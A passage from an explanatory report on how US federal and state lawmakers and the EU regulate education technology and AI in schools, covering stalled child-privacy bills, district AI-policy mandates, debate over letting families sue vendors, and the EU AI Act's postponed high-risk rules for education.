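Congress has moved slowly. The Kids Online Safety Act would make online platforms take reasonable care to protect minors. It passed the Senate in 2024, but Gioino reported in September 2026 that it had stalled since its reintroduction the year before. A related bill, COPPA 2.0, would extend COPPA's protections to teenagers under 17, closing the gap that leaves high school students without any federal consent rule. Neither bill was written mainly for schools. In the week of 30 November, 39 Democrats in Congress asked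 federal regulators, who do not have to act on the request, to investigate Google's plan to cut off its search engine in schools that refuse AI, Keierleber reports.

States have moved faster, but many of their new laws regulate districts rather than vendors. Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, and Virginia now requires one too. Such a policy can set which tools teachers use, but it gives parents no remedy if a vendor misuses the data.

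The hardest question for lawmakers is whether families should be able to sue. Supporters can point to Illinois, where the biometric law produced payments that complaints to regulators had not. Since January 2026, California has also let people harmed by a violation of its law on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, claim at least $1,000. Opponents argue that such laws encourage lawsuits over technical errors, which a large company can afford to settle and a small education vendor cannot. Much of the money also goes to lawyers, as in the Naviance settlement. A legislature could meet some of these objections by giving companies a short period to correct a first mistake and letting families sue over sales of data, unauthorised AI training and failures to delete.

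The European Union has adopted stricter rules but postponed them. Its AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they decide admissions, grade students, steer their learning, assign them to a level of education or watch for cheating in exams. Suppliers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and allow human oversight, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for violations. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for these systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the meantime, European families can use the GDPR, which lets them complain to a regulator free of charge and sue for compensation.
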